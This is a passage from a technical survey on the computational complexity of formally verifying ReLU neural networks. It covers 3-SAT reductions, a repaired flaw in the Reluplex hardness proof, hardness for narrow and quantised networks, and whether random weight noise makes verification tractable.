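In the example, one pattern has q₁, q₂ and p₃ on and the other five neurons off. The equations z₁ = 0, z₂ = 0 and z₃ = 0 then reduce to x₁ − 1 = 0, x₂ − 1 = 0 and −x₃ = 0, so the only candidate is (1, 1, 0). It also meets the two conditions for the clause neurons to be off, which are x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.

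A different pattern has q₁, p₂ and q₃ on and the other five off. Its equations force the input (1, 0, 1), which makes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ equal to 2, so c₂ cannot be off. If c₂ is on instead, y is 1, so neither pattern gives a solution.

For each variable, choosing between pᵢ and qᵢ amounts to choosing between false and true. Searching over activation patterns in this network therefore includes searching over assignments to the formula's variables, and a verifier that could always avoid searching over the patterns would also avoid searching over the assignments.

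In the journal version, Sälzer and Lange extend the argument to every activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, where the certificate names the piece that each neuron uses. They also consider using mixed-integer linear programming, which restricts some variables to whole numbers. For each ReLU, a variable that is 0 or 1 switches between the on and off equations. The switch adds a constant large enough that the unwanted inequalities have no effect, so the constant must exceed any value that the neuron's sum can reach. In general, such a constant is only certain to exist if the specification limits every input, which the proof by guessed patterns does not require.

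### Proving that no bad input exists

Certifying that a network is safe means proving the opposite, that it has no bad input. Deciding whether this is true is a problem in coNP, and the reduction from 3-SAT shows that it is also coNP-hard, meaning that every problem in coNP reduces to it.

Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of any problem A in coNP gives a problem in NP. That problem reduces to 3-SAT, and the gadgets turn the resulting formula into a network. The answer to A is "yes" exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, which is exactly when the network has no bad input. Deciding whether a network is safe is therefore coNP-complete.

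The formula with all eight clauses over three variables gives a safe network. It has three inputs and 14 ReLU neurons, and the forbidden output is y = 8 with every zᵢ equal to 0. Every zᵢ is 0 only at the eight corners of the cube, and exactly one clause fails at each corner, so y is 7 there. The network reaches y = 8 at the centre of the cube, but every zᵢ is −½ there.

This proof of safety took eight evaluations, one for each assignment. The same method needs 2ⁿ evaluations for n variables. A longer formula containing these eight clauses would still have a short proof, because no assignment satisfies all eight. But some unsatisfiable formulas contain no small set of clauses that conflict, and these may not have a short proof.

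### The 2017 proof and its repair

The reduction goes back to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper mainly about a verifier of the same name. The verifier extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLU neurons. In an appendix, Katz and colleagues argue that verification is NP-complete, using the same gadgets for "not", "or" and "and". Sälzer and Lange found one error in the proof of NP membership and another in the proof of NP-hardness.

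The proof of NP membership sets no limit on the length of a bad input, a gap that Sälzer and Lange close with activation patterns. They point out that without such a limit, the proof does not even show that a program would eventually find a bad input if there was one, because a search that guesses inputs cannot run through all the real numbers.

The other error is in the gadget that was meant to keep inputs close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues restricted each input to the range from 0 to 1, chose a very small number ε and computed

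max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε).

They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and stated that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 would satisfy this. But at x = ½ both terms are 0, so the result is 0, which is allowed. Sälzer and Lange note that for any ε up to ½, the gadget accepts every input between 0 and 1.

The input with ½ in every place passes all of these gadgets and makes every "or" gadget output 1. Whether or not a formula is satisfiable, the 2017 construction therefore produces a network that has a bad input. A satisfying assignment still yields a bad input, but the converse, which the reduction also needs, no longer holds.

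Raising the lower end of the permitted range from 0 to ε/2 is enough to fix this, since only inputs within ε/2 of 0 or 1 then pass. In this version, the bad inputs fill small cubes around the corners that represent satisfying assignments. Sälzer and Lange instead chose the exact "bool" gadget, which avoids tracking ε through the rest of the proof. They report that Katz and colleagues also fixed this part in a longer version of their paper, but left the gap about the length of the certificate open.

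Ruan and colleagues published a separate hardness proof, in which a number's sign determines whether it stands for true or false. Sälzer and Lange show that this encoding fails once the network adds numbers. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, so they would stand for the same truth value, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, which have opposite signs. Sälzer and Lange did not repair the proof, because doing so would have added nothing new. The theorem itself was never in serious doubt, as they note when they list the flaws.

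### What follows for the model quantifier

If P and NP differ, any verifier that runs in polynomial time must give a wrong verdict or return "unknown" for infinitely many of the constructed networks. If it failed on only finitely many, a lookup table could correct those failures, and the corrected verifier would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Different verifiers may fail on different networks, so the proof does not identify particular networks that are hard for every algorithm.

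The reduction thus rules out a fast verifier for the class of all ReLU networks, but it does not show how often a verifier would fail. The proof does not involve choosing networks at random, so its conclusion would be the same whether hard networks made up half of all networks or one in a trillion.

Many of the constructed networks are easy to verify. If every clause of the formula contains a literal without a negation, setting all inputs to 1 gives a bad input. A formula with at most seven clauses, each with three different variables, is also easy. A random assignment fails any one clause with probability 1/8, so it fails at least one clause with probability at most 7/8. Some assignment must therefore satisfy every clause, and a verifier can return "violated" after counting the clauses.

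The constructed networks' peculiar weights are weak evidence that trained networks are exempt from the theorem. Gradient descent from a random start is very unlikely to end with every weight at exactly 0, 1 or −1, but the exact numbers matter less than they appear to, because doubling all the weights and the bias that go into a ReLU neuron, and halving the weights that leave it, doesn't change what the network computes. Other reductions work with much narrower classes of network, or still work after small random changes to the weights.

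Katz and colleagues reported the hardness result and successful verification in the same paper. They tested Reluplex on 45 trained networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns. Reluplex proved several properties, including that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. It did not have to try both states of every neuron, because it could ignore or discard many of them during the search. These results are consistent with the theorem, which requires only that each fast verifier fail on some networks. But 45 small networks built for one task are too few to show that trained networks are generally easy to verify.

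## How simple a network can be and still be hard to verify

Most of the obvious restrictions on a network's shape or weights do not make verification fast. The reduction from 3-SAT produces wide networks with one input for every variable. A restriction might help by excluding all such networks while still allowing useful ones. Engineers could then build only permitted networks and verify them quickly, however they had been trained.

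### Shallow, sparse and coarse networks

Verification stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Sälzer and Lange get down to one output by adding the gadgets together. For the two-clause formula used earlier, with the same eight neurons, the output becomes

y = p₁ + q₁ + p₂ + q₂ + p₃ + q₃ − c₁ − c₂.

If the inputs must lie between 0 and 1, each sum pᵢ + qᵢ is at most ½, and it equals ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The clause neurons can only lower the total, so y = 1½ requires every input to be 0 or 1 and every clause to be true. The satisfying input (1, 1, 0) gives 1½, the failing input (1, 0, 1) gives ½, and the centre of the cube gives 0. The specification is also simple, consisting of a box of inputs and one forbidden output value.

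Sparse connections don't help either. The problem remains NP-hard when every ReLU neuron has only one non-zero incoming weight. Such a neuron cannot combine inputs, so Sälzer and Lange give each clause its own output, which adds up the clause's literals, and let the specification ask for a sum of at least 1. The ReLU neurons only keep the inputs at 0 or 1. These networks also contain hidden neurons without an activation function. For networks made purely of ReLU neurons, Sälzer and Lange prove hardness with two non-zero incoming weights per neuron, using a nested "or" gadget:

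max(0, 1 − max(0, max(0, 1 − a − b) − c)).

In the 2021 version of their paper, Sälzer and Lange left open the case of one hidden layer with at most two non-zero inputs per neuron. They expected an answer to be only of theoretical interest.

Verification is NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases all come from the set {−c, 0, d}, for any positive fractions c and d, so the hardness does not depend on the particular weights −1, 0, ½ and 1. The inputs 1/c and −d/c² stand for true and false, and chains of neurons build the other constants by repeated multiplication. If the specification may contain arbitrary linear inequalities, the problem is NP-hard even when all weights and biases are −c or c. To imitate a missing connection, Sälzer and Lange duplicate a neuron and give the two copies opposite weights, so their contributions cancel.

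Many networks used in practice are quantised, which means that they store weights and do arithmetic in a small fixed number of bits. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that verification remains NP-complete for these networks, so its hardness does not depend on computing with exact fractions. The result holds for specifications made of linear inequalities and for specifications in bit-vector logic, which can refer to individual bits.

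A 2021 result by Henzinger and colleagues had suggested that quantisation makes verification harder still. They proved that verification is PSPACE-hard for bit-vector specifications and networks that are given with exact weights but run at a separately stated precision. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains NP and is probably larger. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the specification language, but they also show that verification with bit-vector specifications stays NP-complete when the network's own precision is fixed, so the separately stated precision must matter too. A precision written as a decimal number can require numbers exponentially longer than its own written form.

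### Four neurons per layer

The width of the networks so far, meaning the number of neurons per hidden layer, still grows with the formula. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study deep, narrow networks with a single input x between 0 and 1. The question is whether some x makes the output exactly 0.

At width 4, this problem is NP-complete. At width 3, it is NP-complete if x must come from a discrete set of numbers that encode truth assignments. At width 1, it can be solved in polynomial time. Each layer is then monotone, so the whole network is too, and the inputs with output 0 form a single interval that is easy to compute. Width 2 is open whether or not x is restricted to a discrete set, and width 3 is open for arbitrary inputs. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that width 2 is already NP-hard. Their paper is dated 6 October 2026, so other researchers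 have had almost no time to check it.

The construction encodes an assignment as a single number x, written in base 4 with one digit per variable, where 1 means true and 3 means false. For example, the assignment that makes X₁ and X₃ true and X₂ false becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64.

A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot read the first digit of an ordinary binary number, which jumps from 0 to 1 at ½. In the base-4 code, numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1, so the network's output can change gradually across the gap. To read the first digit, the network computes a function that equals 1 up to ½, 8x − 3 between ½ and ¾, and 3 from ¾ onwards.

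The network then works like a small program that stores two numbers, x and a flag p. It reads a digit of x, removes it by computing 4x minus the digit, and puts it back at the far end by adding the digit times 4⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. After n steps, x is back to its original value and ready for the next clause. At the start of each clause, the network replaces p with ¾ + p/4. The first true literal in the clause removes the ¾.

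With the earlier formula (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) and the input 29/64, the numbers develop as follows:

| Step | Digit read | Literal | x afterwards | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃ | | | 29/64 | ¾ |
| X₁ | 1 | true | 53/64 | 0 |
| X₂ | 3 | false | 23/64 | 0 |
| X₃ | 1 | true | 29/64 | 0 |
| Start of ¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃ | | | 29/64 | ¾ |
| ¬X₁ | 1 | false | 53/64 | ¾ |
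| X₂ | 3 | false | 23/64 | ¾ |
| ¬X₃ | 1 | false | 29/64 | ¾ |

The final flag is ¾, or 0.30 in base 4, where the 3 marks the failed clause and the 0 marks the satisfied one. The flag ends at 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause, as with 23/64, which encodes (1, 1, 0). Another subnetwork counts the 3s to get the number of failed clauses. Storing x and p while computing with one of them takes three neurons per layer, which explains the width-3 result.

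### Rejecting inputs that encode nothing

Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain other digits and encode no assignment. To lift the result to arbitrary inputs, Bournez and colleagues need a subnetwork that outputs 0 on the valid codes and something clearly larger elsewhere. They start from a function F that looks only at the first digit:

- If the digit is 1, F(x) = 4x − 1.
- If the digit is 3, F(x) = 4x − 3.
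- If the digit is 0 or 2, F(x) = 1.

F strips off a valid digit and sends everything else to 1, where it stays because F(1) = 1. For three variables, the network applies F three times, taking the code 29/64 to 13/16, then to ¼ and then to 0. The number 3/8 (0.12 in base 4) goes to ½ and then to 1. After n applications of this one small function, the result is 0 on exactly the 2ⁿ valid codes.

However, F jumps from 1 to 0 at ¼ and at ¾, and no ReLU network can compute a jump. Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep line over a short interval of length ε. This creates false zeros, because the line takes the values ¼ and ¾, and applying the function again sends both to 0. With two variables, for example, the input ¼ − ε/4 goes to ¼ and then to 0, although it is not a valid code.

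Bournez and colleagues prove that every false zero lies within ε of a valid code, possibly one with fewer digits. In the example, that code is ¼, which has the single digit 1. Another subnetwork completes short codes by filling the missing places with 1s, so the network treats the false zero almost exactly like 0.11, the assignment that makes both variables true. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this assignment also fails some clause, so the network's count of failed clauses is at least about 1.

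The final output is the number of failed clauses plus the value left over from F, which a fourth neuron in each layer carries past the clause computations. The output is 0 for some input if the formula is satisfiable, and at least ½ for every input if it is not.

The proof needs an extremely small ε because small errors grow. Near a valid code, each digit-reading step multiplies an error in x by 4, and with m clauses there are mn such steps, so the error grows by a factor of 4ᵐⁿ. Bournez and colleagues put an upper bound of 4²ᵐⁿ on the Lipschitz constant of the clause stages, which is the largest factor by which those stages can magnify the difference between two inputs. Their proof assumes a factor of at most 16 per step, although one of its estimates is 32. The total bound still holds whenever mn is at least 2, because the errors passed from x to p add up to less than 11 × 4ᵐⁿ.

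The counter also magnifies errors, so they set ε to 4 to the power −(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2). For the formula with three variables and two clauses, this is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the gap between 1 and the next larger number in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. For 10 variables and 40 clauses, it is about 10⁻¹⁴⁸², far below the smallest positive number this format can hold. Written as an exact fraction, ε takes only about 5,000 bits, so the reduction still runs in polynomial time. But on hardware that stores x in 16 bits, a verifier could try all 65,536 inputs. One-input networks are therefore hard to verify only if the precision can grow with the formula, whereas the quantised networks of Alsmann and colleagues can have many inputs.

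### Approximate answers are hard too

Bournez and colleagues show that the smallest output of a width-4 network is hard even to approximate. For any small η > 0, it is NP-hard to tell networks whose smallest output is 0 from networks whose smallest output is at least (⅛ − η)m. The fraction ⅛ comes from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than ⅞ of the clauses.

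Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a ReLU network's largest output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. The difficulty is telling zero from a small positive number, because even an estimate within a factor of a million must be 0 whenever the true maximum is 0.

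For local robustness, the natural quantity to approximate is the distance from a reference input to the nearest bad input, often called the robustness radius. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry list computing this radius exactly as a known NP-hard problem.

The 3-SAT gadgets show that the distance to the nearest bad input is also hard to approximate. Suppose the earlier network with separate "bool" outputs has one more input t, which enters every clause neuron with weight −1/K for some large K. The reference input has t = 0 and every other coordinate ½, and distance is the largest change to any coordinate. If the formula is satisfiable, the nearest bad input is a corner of the cube, at distance ½. If it is unsatisfiable, some clause neuron stays on until t reaches K, so the nearest bad input is at distance K. A fast algorithm that always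 certified a safe radius at least 1/K of the true one would certify at most ½ in the satisfiable case and at least 1 in the other, so it would solve 3-SAT. K can be a million or more, because it takes only a few digits to write down.

### What has to stay fixed

Limiting the number of inputs, like limiting the number of ReLU neurons, can make verification tractable. Ferlez and Shoukry prove this for networks with one hidden layer. With n neurons and d inputs, the neurons' switching boundaries divide the input space into regions whose number grows like nᵈ. Known algorithms can list these regions in polynomial time, and linear programming can then check the specification on each one. The theorem applies when the number of inputs, the number of outputs and the specification are fixed and only the number of neurons grows.

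The maximum number of regions depends heavily on the fixed number of inputs. A thousand neurons produce at most 500,501 regions with two inputs, but up to about 2.7 × 10²³ with ten.

Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar theorem for two-level lattice networks, which compute the largest of several minimums of linear functions. They point out that verification time here is measured relative to the size of the network, and some deep networks would become exponentially larger if rewritten in lattice form.

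For deeper networks, enumerating regions takes about n^(hd) steps, where d is the number of inputs, h the number of hidden layers and n the number of neurons in each layer. This is polynomial if h and d are both fixed, but the exponent quickly becomes impractical. An algorithm that took, say, 2ᵈ × n³ steps would be better, because extra inputs would increase the running time without raising the power of n. Froese and colleagues show that no algorithm of this kind exists, even for one hidden layer, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. Their reduction starts from the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a graph, one of each of k colours, and produces a neural network whose number of inputs is only proportional to k. It implies that region enumeration is essentially optimal if 3-SAT requires exponential time.

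The kind of algorithm they rule out does exist for checking that no two inputs to a network with one hidden layer share an output. Its running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in the number of neurons. Froese and colleagues show that this advantage, too, is lost with a second hidden layer.

Froese and colleagues also prove NP-hardness for a single input when the depth may grow, so fixing the number of inputs without fixing the depth does not remove the hardness.

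| Held fixed | Free to grow | Exact verification | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ReLU neurons | Everything else | Polynomial | Sälzer and Lange |
| One hidden layer, numbers of inputs and outputs, specification | Neurons | Polynomial | Ferlez and Shoukry |
| Depth and number of inputs | Neurons per layer | Polynomial, with an exponent that rises with both | Froese and colleagues |
| One input, width 1 | Depth | Polynomial | Bournez and colleagues |
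| One hidden layer, one output | Inputs and neurons | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| One input | Depth and neurons per layer | NP-complete | Froese and colleagues |
| One input, width 4 | Depth | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |

Few of the polynomial cases are much use for large modern networks, which have many inputs, many layers and many neurons at once.

### What marks a constructed network

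Sälzer and Lange conclude that useful classes of networks with fast verification are unlikely to exist. Their results support this for classes defined by shape or by permitted weight values. Such a class contains every arrangement of the permitted weights, including those that encode formulas. Networks produced by ordinary training form a class defined instead by how their weights were produced, so it matters which features of the formula-encoding networks the proofs need.

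The formula can also be encoded in the specification instead of the weights. Suppose a network outputs the sum of the distances |xᵢ − ½| over the formula's n variables, and the specification allows only inputs between 0 and 1 for which each clause's literals add up to at least 1. These constraints are all linear inequalities, and the output can equal n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network itself depends only on n. Excluding networks whose weights encode a formula therefore does not guarantee fast verification if the specification can be any list of linear inequalities. Anyone who claims that trained networks are easy to verify has to state which specifications the claim covers.

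Only the narrow construction has a huge Lipschitz constant. Sälzer and Lange's network with one hidden layer and one output magnifies a change in its inputs by a factor of at most n + 3m. With a single input, however, rapid growth is unavoidable unless P = NP. The narrow networks either output 0 somewhere or output at least ½ everywhere. If the Lipschitz constant is L, checking slightly more than L evenly spaced inputs distinguishes these cases, so a constant that grew only polynomially would give a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. With n inputs, an evenly spaced grid needs exponentially many points, so a wide network can be hard to verify even without a huge Lipschitz constant.

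| Mark | Role in the proofs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that spell out clauses | Essential if the specification is a plain box of inputs with fixed output limits | The formula has to appear in the weights or in the specification |
| Gadgets that single out 2ⁿ separate inputs | Essential to the 3-SAT reductions | Without them, the input with ½ everywhere satisfies every clause |
| Specially chosen input regions | Incidental, except in the width-3 result and when the specification carries the formula | All real inputs or a simple box are enough elsewhere |
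| Exact weights such as −1, ½ and 1 | Incidental | Any set {−c, 0, d} works |
| One input per variable | Incidental | One number can hold all the variables as digits |
| No training data | Incidental | The proofs use only the finished weights, and would apply equally if training had produced them |
| Lipschitz constant of order 4^Θ(mn), meaning 4 to a power proportional to mn | Faster-than-polynomial growth is essential to the one-input construction, the exact rate incidental | A less steep one-input network could be checked on a grid, while wide constructions need no steepness |

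## Whether random noise in the weights removes the hardness

The networks constructed in the hardness proofs contain weights that match one another exactly, and gradient descent almost never produces exact matches. If the hardness depends on them, a little random noise in the weights would make verification fast, and the proofs would matter much less for trained networks.

A small change to one bias can remove every bad input from the two-clause network in the basic reduction. A bad input must give y = 2 and z₁ = z₂ = z₃ = 0, where y = 2 − c₁ − c₂. Since c₁ and c₂ are never negative, lowering the output bias from 2 to 1.999 keeps y below 2, and a network with six bad inputs becomes safe. With continuous random noise in every weight and bias, a bad input must satisfy four exact equations with only three inputs to adjust. With probability one there is no such input, so a program that always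 printed "holds" would be right about almost every noisy copy.

### Smoothed analysis and the simplex method

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, introduced a way to study such fragility. An adversary picks an instance, and random noise then shifts every number in it slightly. The smoothed complexity of an algorithm is its expected running time after the noise, for the adversary's best choice of instance:

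max over x of E[ T(x + σ‖x‖g) ]

Here T is the running time, g is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers, ‖x‖ measures how large the numbers in x are, and σ is the noise level. This becomes worst-case analysis as σ shrinks to 0, and average-case analysis when σ is so large that the noise swamps x. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if its expected running time stays below a polynomial in the size of the instance and 1/σ. Spielman and Teng's survey *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* compares adding the noise to blurring a plot of running time against instances. Smoothed complexity is the highest peak left after the blurring, which removes isolated spikes but not broad plateaus.

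Spielman and Teng's test case was the simplex method for linear programs, which moves from corner to corner of the feasible region to improve the objective. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But for almost every major rule for choosing the next corner, mathematicians have built linear programs that force exponentially many steps. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity. Their first bound on the number of steps grew like σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶ for d variables and n constraints. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, lowered it to about σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4). They note that researchers commonly read such results as showing that the bad linear programs depend on very brittle small-scale structure.

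Earlier work gave reason to doubt that random noise in the weights would make verification easy. Roughgarden (2017), in *Smoothed Complexity and Pseudopolynomial-Time Algorithms*, explains that a binary optimisation problem, which asks for the best list of yes-or-no choices, has a smoothed polynomial algorithm essentially when it has an algorithm that is fast on instances with small numbers. Splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums has such an algorithm, because the problem's hardness comes from long numbers. The criterion does not strictly apply to verification, which has real-valued inputs. But verification stays NP-hard even when all weights come from a set as small as {−c, 0, d}, which suggests that its hardness does not come from long numbers.

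### Four ReLUs per clause

In July 2026, Mojtaba Soltanalian concluded in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that random noise in the weights does not remove the hardness. His networks take inputs between 0 and 1, and the specification requires that the output never exceed a threshold τ. An inequality can tolerate some noise, unlike the exact equations of the two-clause network.

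Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ be the values of a clause's three literals, with 1 − xᵢ for a negated variable as before, and let L be their average. The clause gets four ReLU neurons:

- hⱼ = max(0, ℓⱼ − ½), for j = 1, 2, 3
- r = max(0, L − ⅓)

It contributes ⅔(h₁ + h₂ + h₃) − r to the output, and the output g(x) is the sum over all clauses. The first three neurons reward true literals, and the fourth takes back the surplus when more than one literal is true:

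| True literals in the clause | ⅔(h₁ + h₂ + h₃) | r | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

The input with every coordinate equal to ½, which broke the 2017 reduction, scores low here. All three reward neurons are off and r is 1/6, so every clause contributes −1/6.

No other in-between input helps either. Let D be the sum of the three literals' distances from the nearer of 0 and 1. A little algebra turns the clause's contribution into min(L, ⅓) − D/3. Now round every input to 0 or 1, with ½ going up to 1. If rounding makes the clause true, its contribution was at most ⅓ before and is exactly ⅓ afterwards. If rounding makes the clause false, each literal's value was the same as its distance from 0. In that case L = D/3, so the contribution was at most 0 before and is exactly 0 afterwards. Rounding therefore never lowers the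 output, and some truth assignment always achieves the maximum. With m clauses, and u* for the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied,

max g(x) = (m − u*)/3.

The formula whose eight clauses cover every sign pattern over three variables is a good test. Every assignment fails exactly one clause, so u* = 1 and the maximum is 7/3. At (0, 0, 0), the clause without negations contributes 0 and the other seven contribute ⅓ each. To get a satisfiable formula of the same size, Soltanalian replaces the clause without negations with a copy of one of the others. All eight clauses then hold at (0, 0, 0), and the maximum rises to 8/3. A threshold of 5/2 is halfway between these maxima, so the output has to move by 1/6 before a verdict can change.

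### Why one unsatisfied clause is not enough

That margin of 1/6 would be too small in a large network. An unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that fails only one of its m clauses, which makes the maximum (m − 1)/3, against m/3 for a satisfiable formula. This gap stays at 1/3 while the number of noisy weights grows with m, so at any fixed noise level, the two cases become indistinguishable once the network is large enough.

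The construction needs formulas that are either satisfiable or far from satisfiable. When each clause contains three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, so some assignment always satisfies at least that fraction. Johan Håstad proved in *Some optimal inapproximability results* (2002) that, for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which some assignment satisfies every clause from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε. An algorithm for this task may give any answer on formulas that fall in between.

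Håstad's proof builds on the PCP theorem, which says that anyone can write a proof of membership in an NP problem so that a randomised checker needs to read only a constant number of its bits. The PCP theorem already implies some gap for 3-SAT. Earlier researchers had widened that gap step by step, and Håstad reached the largest one possible. Soltanalian's argument would work with any fixed gap, but a wider gap lets it tolerate more noise.

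With ε = 1/40, the upper fraction is 9/10, so every assignment to a formula that is far from satisfiable fails at least m/10 clauses. The network's maximum is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 3m/10 if it is far from satisfiable. The threshold 19m/60 lies halfway between, with a margin of m/60 on each side.

### Margin against noise

The noise model adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and bias. It then rounds each result to a fine grid, so that the verifier still receives exact fractions, and clips it to between −2 and 2. The original weights lie between −1 and 1, and the input box and the threshold do not change. The theorem uses σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

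Soltanalian bounds the change in the output by adding up the largest effect that each parameter could have on it. Changing a weight or bias inside a hidden neuron by t changes that neuron's output by at most t, because the inputs are at most 1. The neuron's outgoing weight can at most double this effect. Changing the outgoing weight itself by t changes the network's output by at most ½t or ⅔t, depending on the type of neuron. With at most 14 parameters per clause and a few extras, these effects add up to less than 23m times the size of the change. A Gaussian change has average size 0.8σ, so the bound averages at most 0.8 × 23m × 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.009m, which is less than the margin of m/60, or about 0.017m.

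With 1,000 clauses, the upper bound on how far the noise moves the output averages about 9, which is below the margin of 16.7. The bound is a sum of thousands of independent terms, so it typically differs from its average by less than 0.1. With only one unsatisfied clause, the margin would have been 0.17.

Both the margin and the average noise grow in proportion to the number of clauses m, but the random fluctuations grow only like √m. The probability that noise changes the correct verdict is therefore at most e^(−m/8), which is about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ for 1,000 clauses. This bound is weak when m is small, so the construction first makes 64 copies of the formula with renamed variables, which guarantees m ≥ 64 and a probability below 0.04%.

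Håstad's theorem is needed only for the stronger result that the problem is still hard when the noise level σ stays fixed as the networks grow. If σ may shrink like 1/m, the same calculation works for ordinary 3-SAT with its margin of 1/6. A running time polynomial in the network's size and 1/σ would still be polynomial in m, so this simpler argument already rules out polynomial smoothed complexity under the same complexity assumption.

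### How a fast verifier would put NP inside BPP

Suppose a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on noisy copies of every network. A randomised program could then solve the gap version of 3-SAT:

1. Translate the formula into a network.
2. Draw random noise and add it to the weights and biases.
3. Run the verifier for at most 100 times its expected running time.
4. Report "satisfiable" if the verifier returns "violated", and "far from satisfiable" otherwise.

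The algorithm can fail in three ways. The noise changes the correct verdict with probability below 0.04%. The verifier runs out of time with probability at most 1%, because a running time exceeds 100 times its average with at most that probability. A computer cannot sample from a Gaussian exactly, but the grid has few enough points that the program can approximate the right distribution with an error of at most 1%. These add up to just over 2%, far below the one third that BPP allows. Since the gap problem is NP-hard, every problem in NP would be in BPP. If P equals BPP, then P would also equal NP.

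This argument extends to verifiers that sometimes return "unknown". Suppose a polynomial-time verifier's verdicts are always correct, but it decides only 1% of the noisy copies of each network. The program can redraw the noise until it gets a verdict. The noise changes the answer for at most 0.04% of the copies, so at most about 4% of the verdicts are wrong for the original network, which is within the error that BPP allows. So unless NP is inside BPP, any such verifier must return "unknown" on more than 99% of the noisy copies of some networks.

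*Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, 2020) describes three possibilities for the instances near a hard one. Most of them may be easy, as Spielman and Teng found for the simplex method, or only a few may be. The third possibility is that the original is hard even to approximate, in which case solving any nearby instance also solves the original. Soltanalian's networks are close to this third case, apart from a small chance of unlucky noise.

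A problem can also stay hard under noise without such a gap. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone, and researchers had conjectured that noise would make equilibria easy to find. *Computing Nash Equilibria* gave evidence against this for small noise, and Boodaghians and colleagues proved hardness under noise of constant size, even though much faster algorithms exist for approximate equilibria. The simplex method's success under noise is therefore weak evidence that noise makes other problems easy.

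### A second construction from graphs

The theorem does not depend on the particular clause neurons. Soltanalian sketches an alternative that starts from MaxCut, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The network has one input per point and two ReLU neurons per edge:

g(x) = Σ [max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ)] = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

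The sum runs over all edges. With the other inputs fixed, g is convex in each input, so moving that input to at least one of the endpoints, 0 or 1, does not lower the output. Repeating this for every input divides the vertices into two groups, and the maximum of g is the size of the largest cut. For a triangle, the maximum is 2, because any division leaves at least one edge inside a group.

Håstad also proved that approximating the largest cut within any factor below 17/16 is NP-hard. The largest cut always contains at least half the edges, so this constant factor gives a margin proportional to the number of edges, as the proof requires. The weights in these networks are all 1 or −1 and each neuron compares two inputs, so no individual neuron looks contrived.

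### The computational checks

Soltanalian also checked the algebra numerically on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses. He found u* by trying every assignment and maximised the corresponding networks with a separate optimisation program. The maxima matched (m − u*)/3 to within 10⁻¹⁴.

He then added noise to the two eight-clause networks, using 300 copies of each at ten noise levels. Because each network had only three inputs, he could find each noisy maximum by checking up to 8,436 candidate points. To study larger networks, he combined up to 128 blocks, each with its own inputs, and added their outputs. At σ = 0.042, about 86 times the level in the theorem, the verdict was still right for 69.5% of single blocks and 99.1% of 128-block networks. At σ = 0.063, the noise shifted the maxima consistently in one direction, and adding blocks no longer brought the success rate close to 100%.

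A further experiment shows why the margin has to grow. It measured the noise level at which the bound on the output's movement guarantees the right verdict half the time. As the number of blocks rose from one to 128, this level stayed near 0.0011 when every block had an unsatisfied clause, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one block did.

These computations do not measure how long verification takes. The combined networks are easy to verify because their blocks share no inputs, so a verifier could treat each block separately. Soltanalian describes the computations as diagnostics for the proof and says they are not evidence for the complexity theorem or evidence that typical trained networks are hard to verify after noise is added.

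### How far the theorem reaches

The adversary still chooses the starting network, so every noisy copy in the proof lies close to a network that encodes a formula. Training may never produce a network close to one of these. Soltanalian also does not rule out fast algorithms for networks with few neurons that switch on and off within the allowed inputs, or for networks whose output never falls as their inputs rise.

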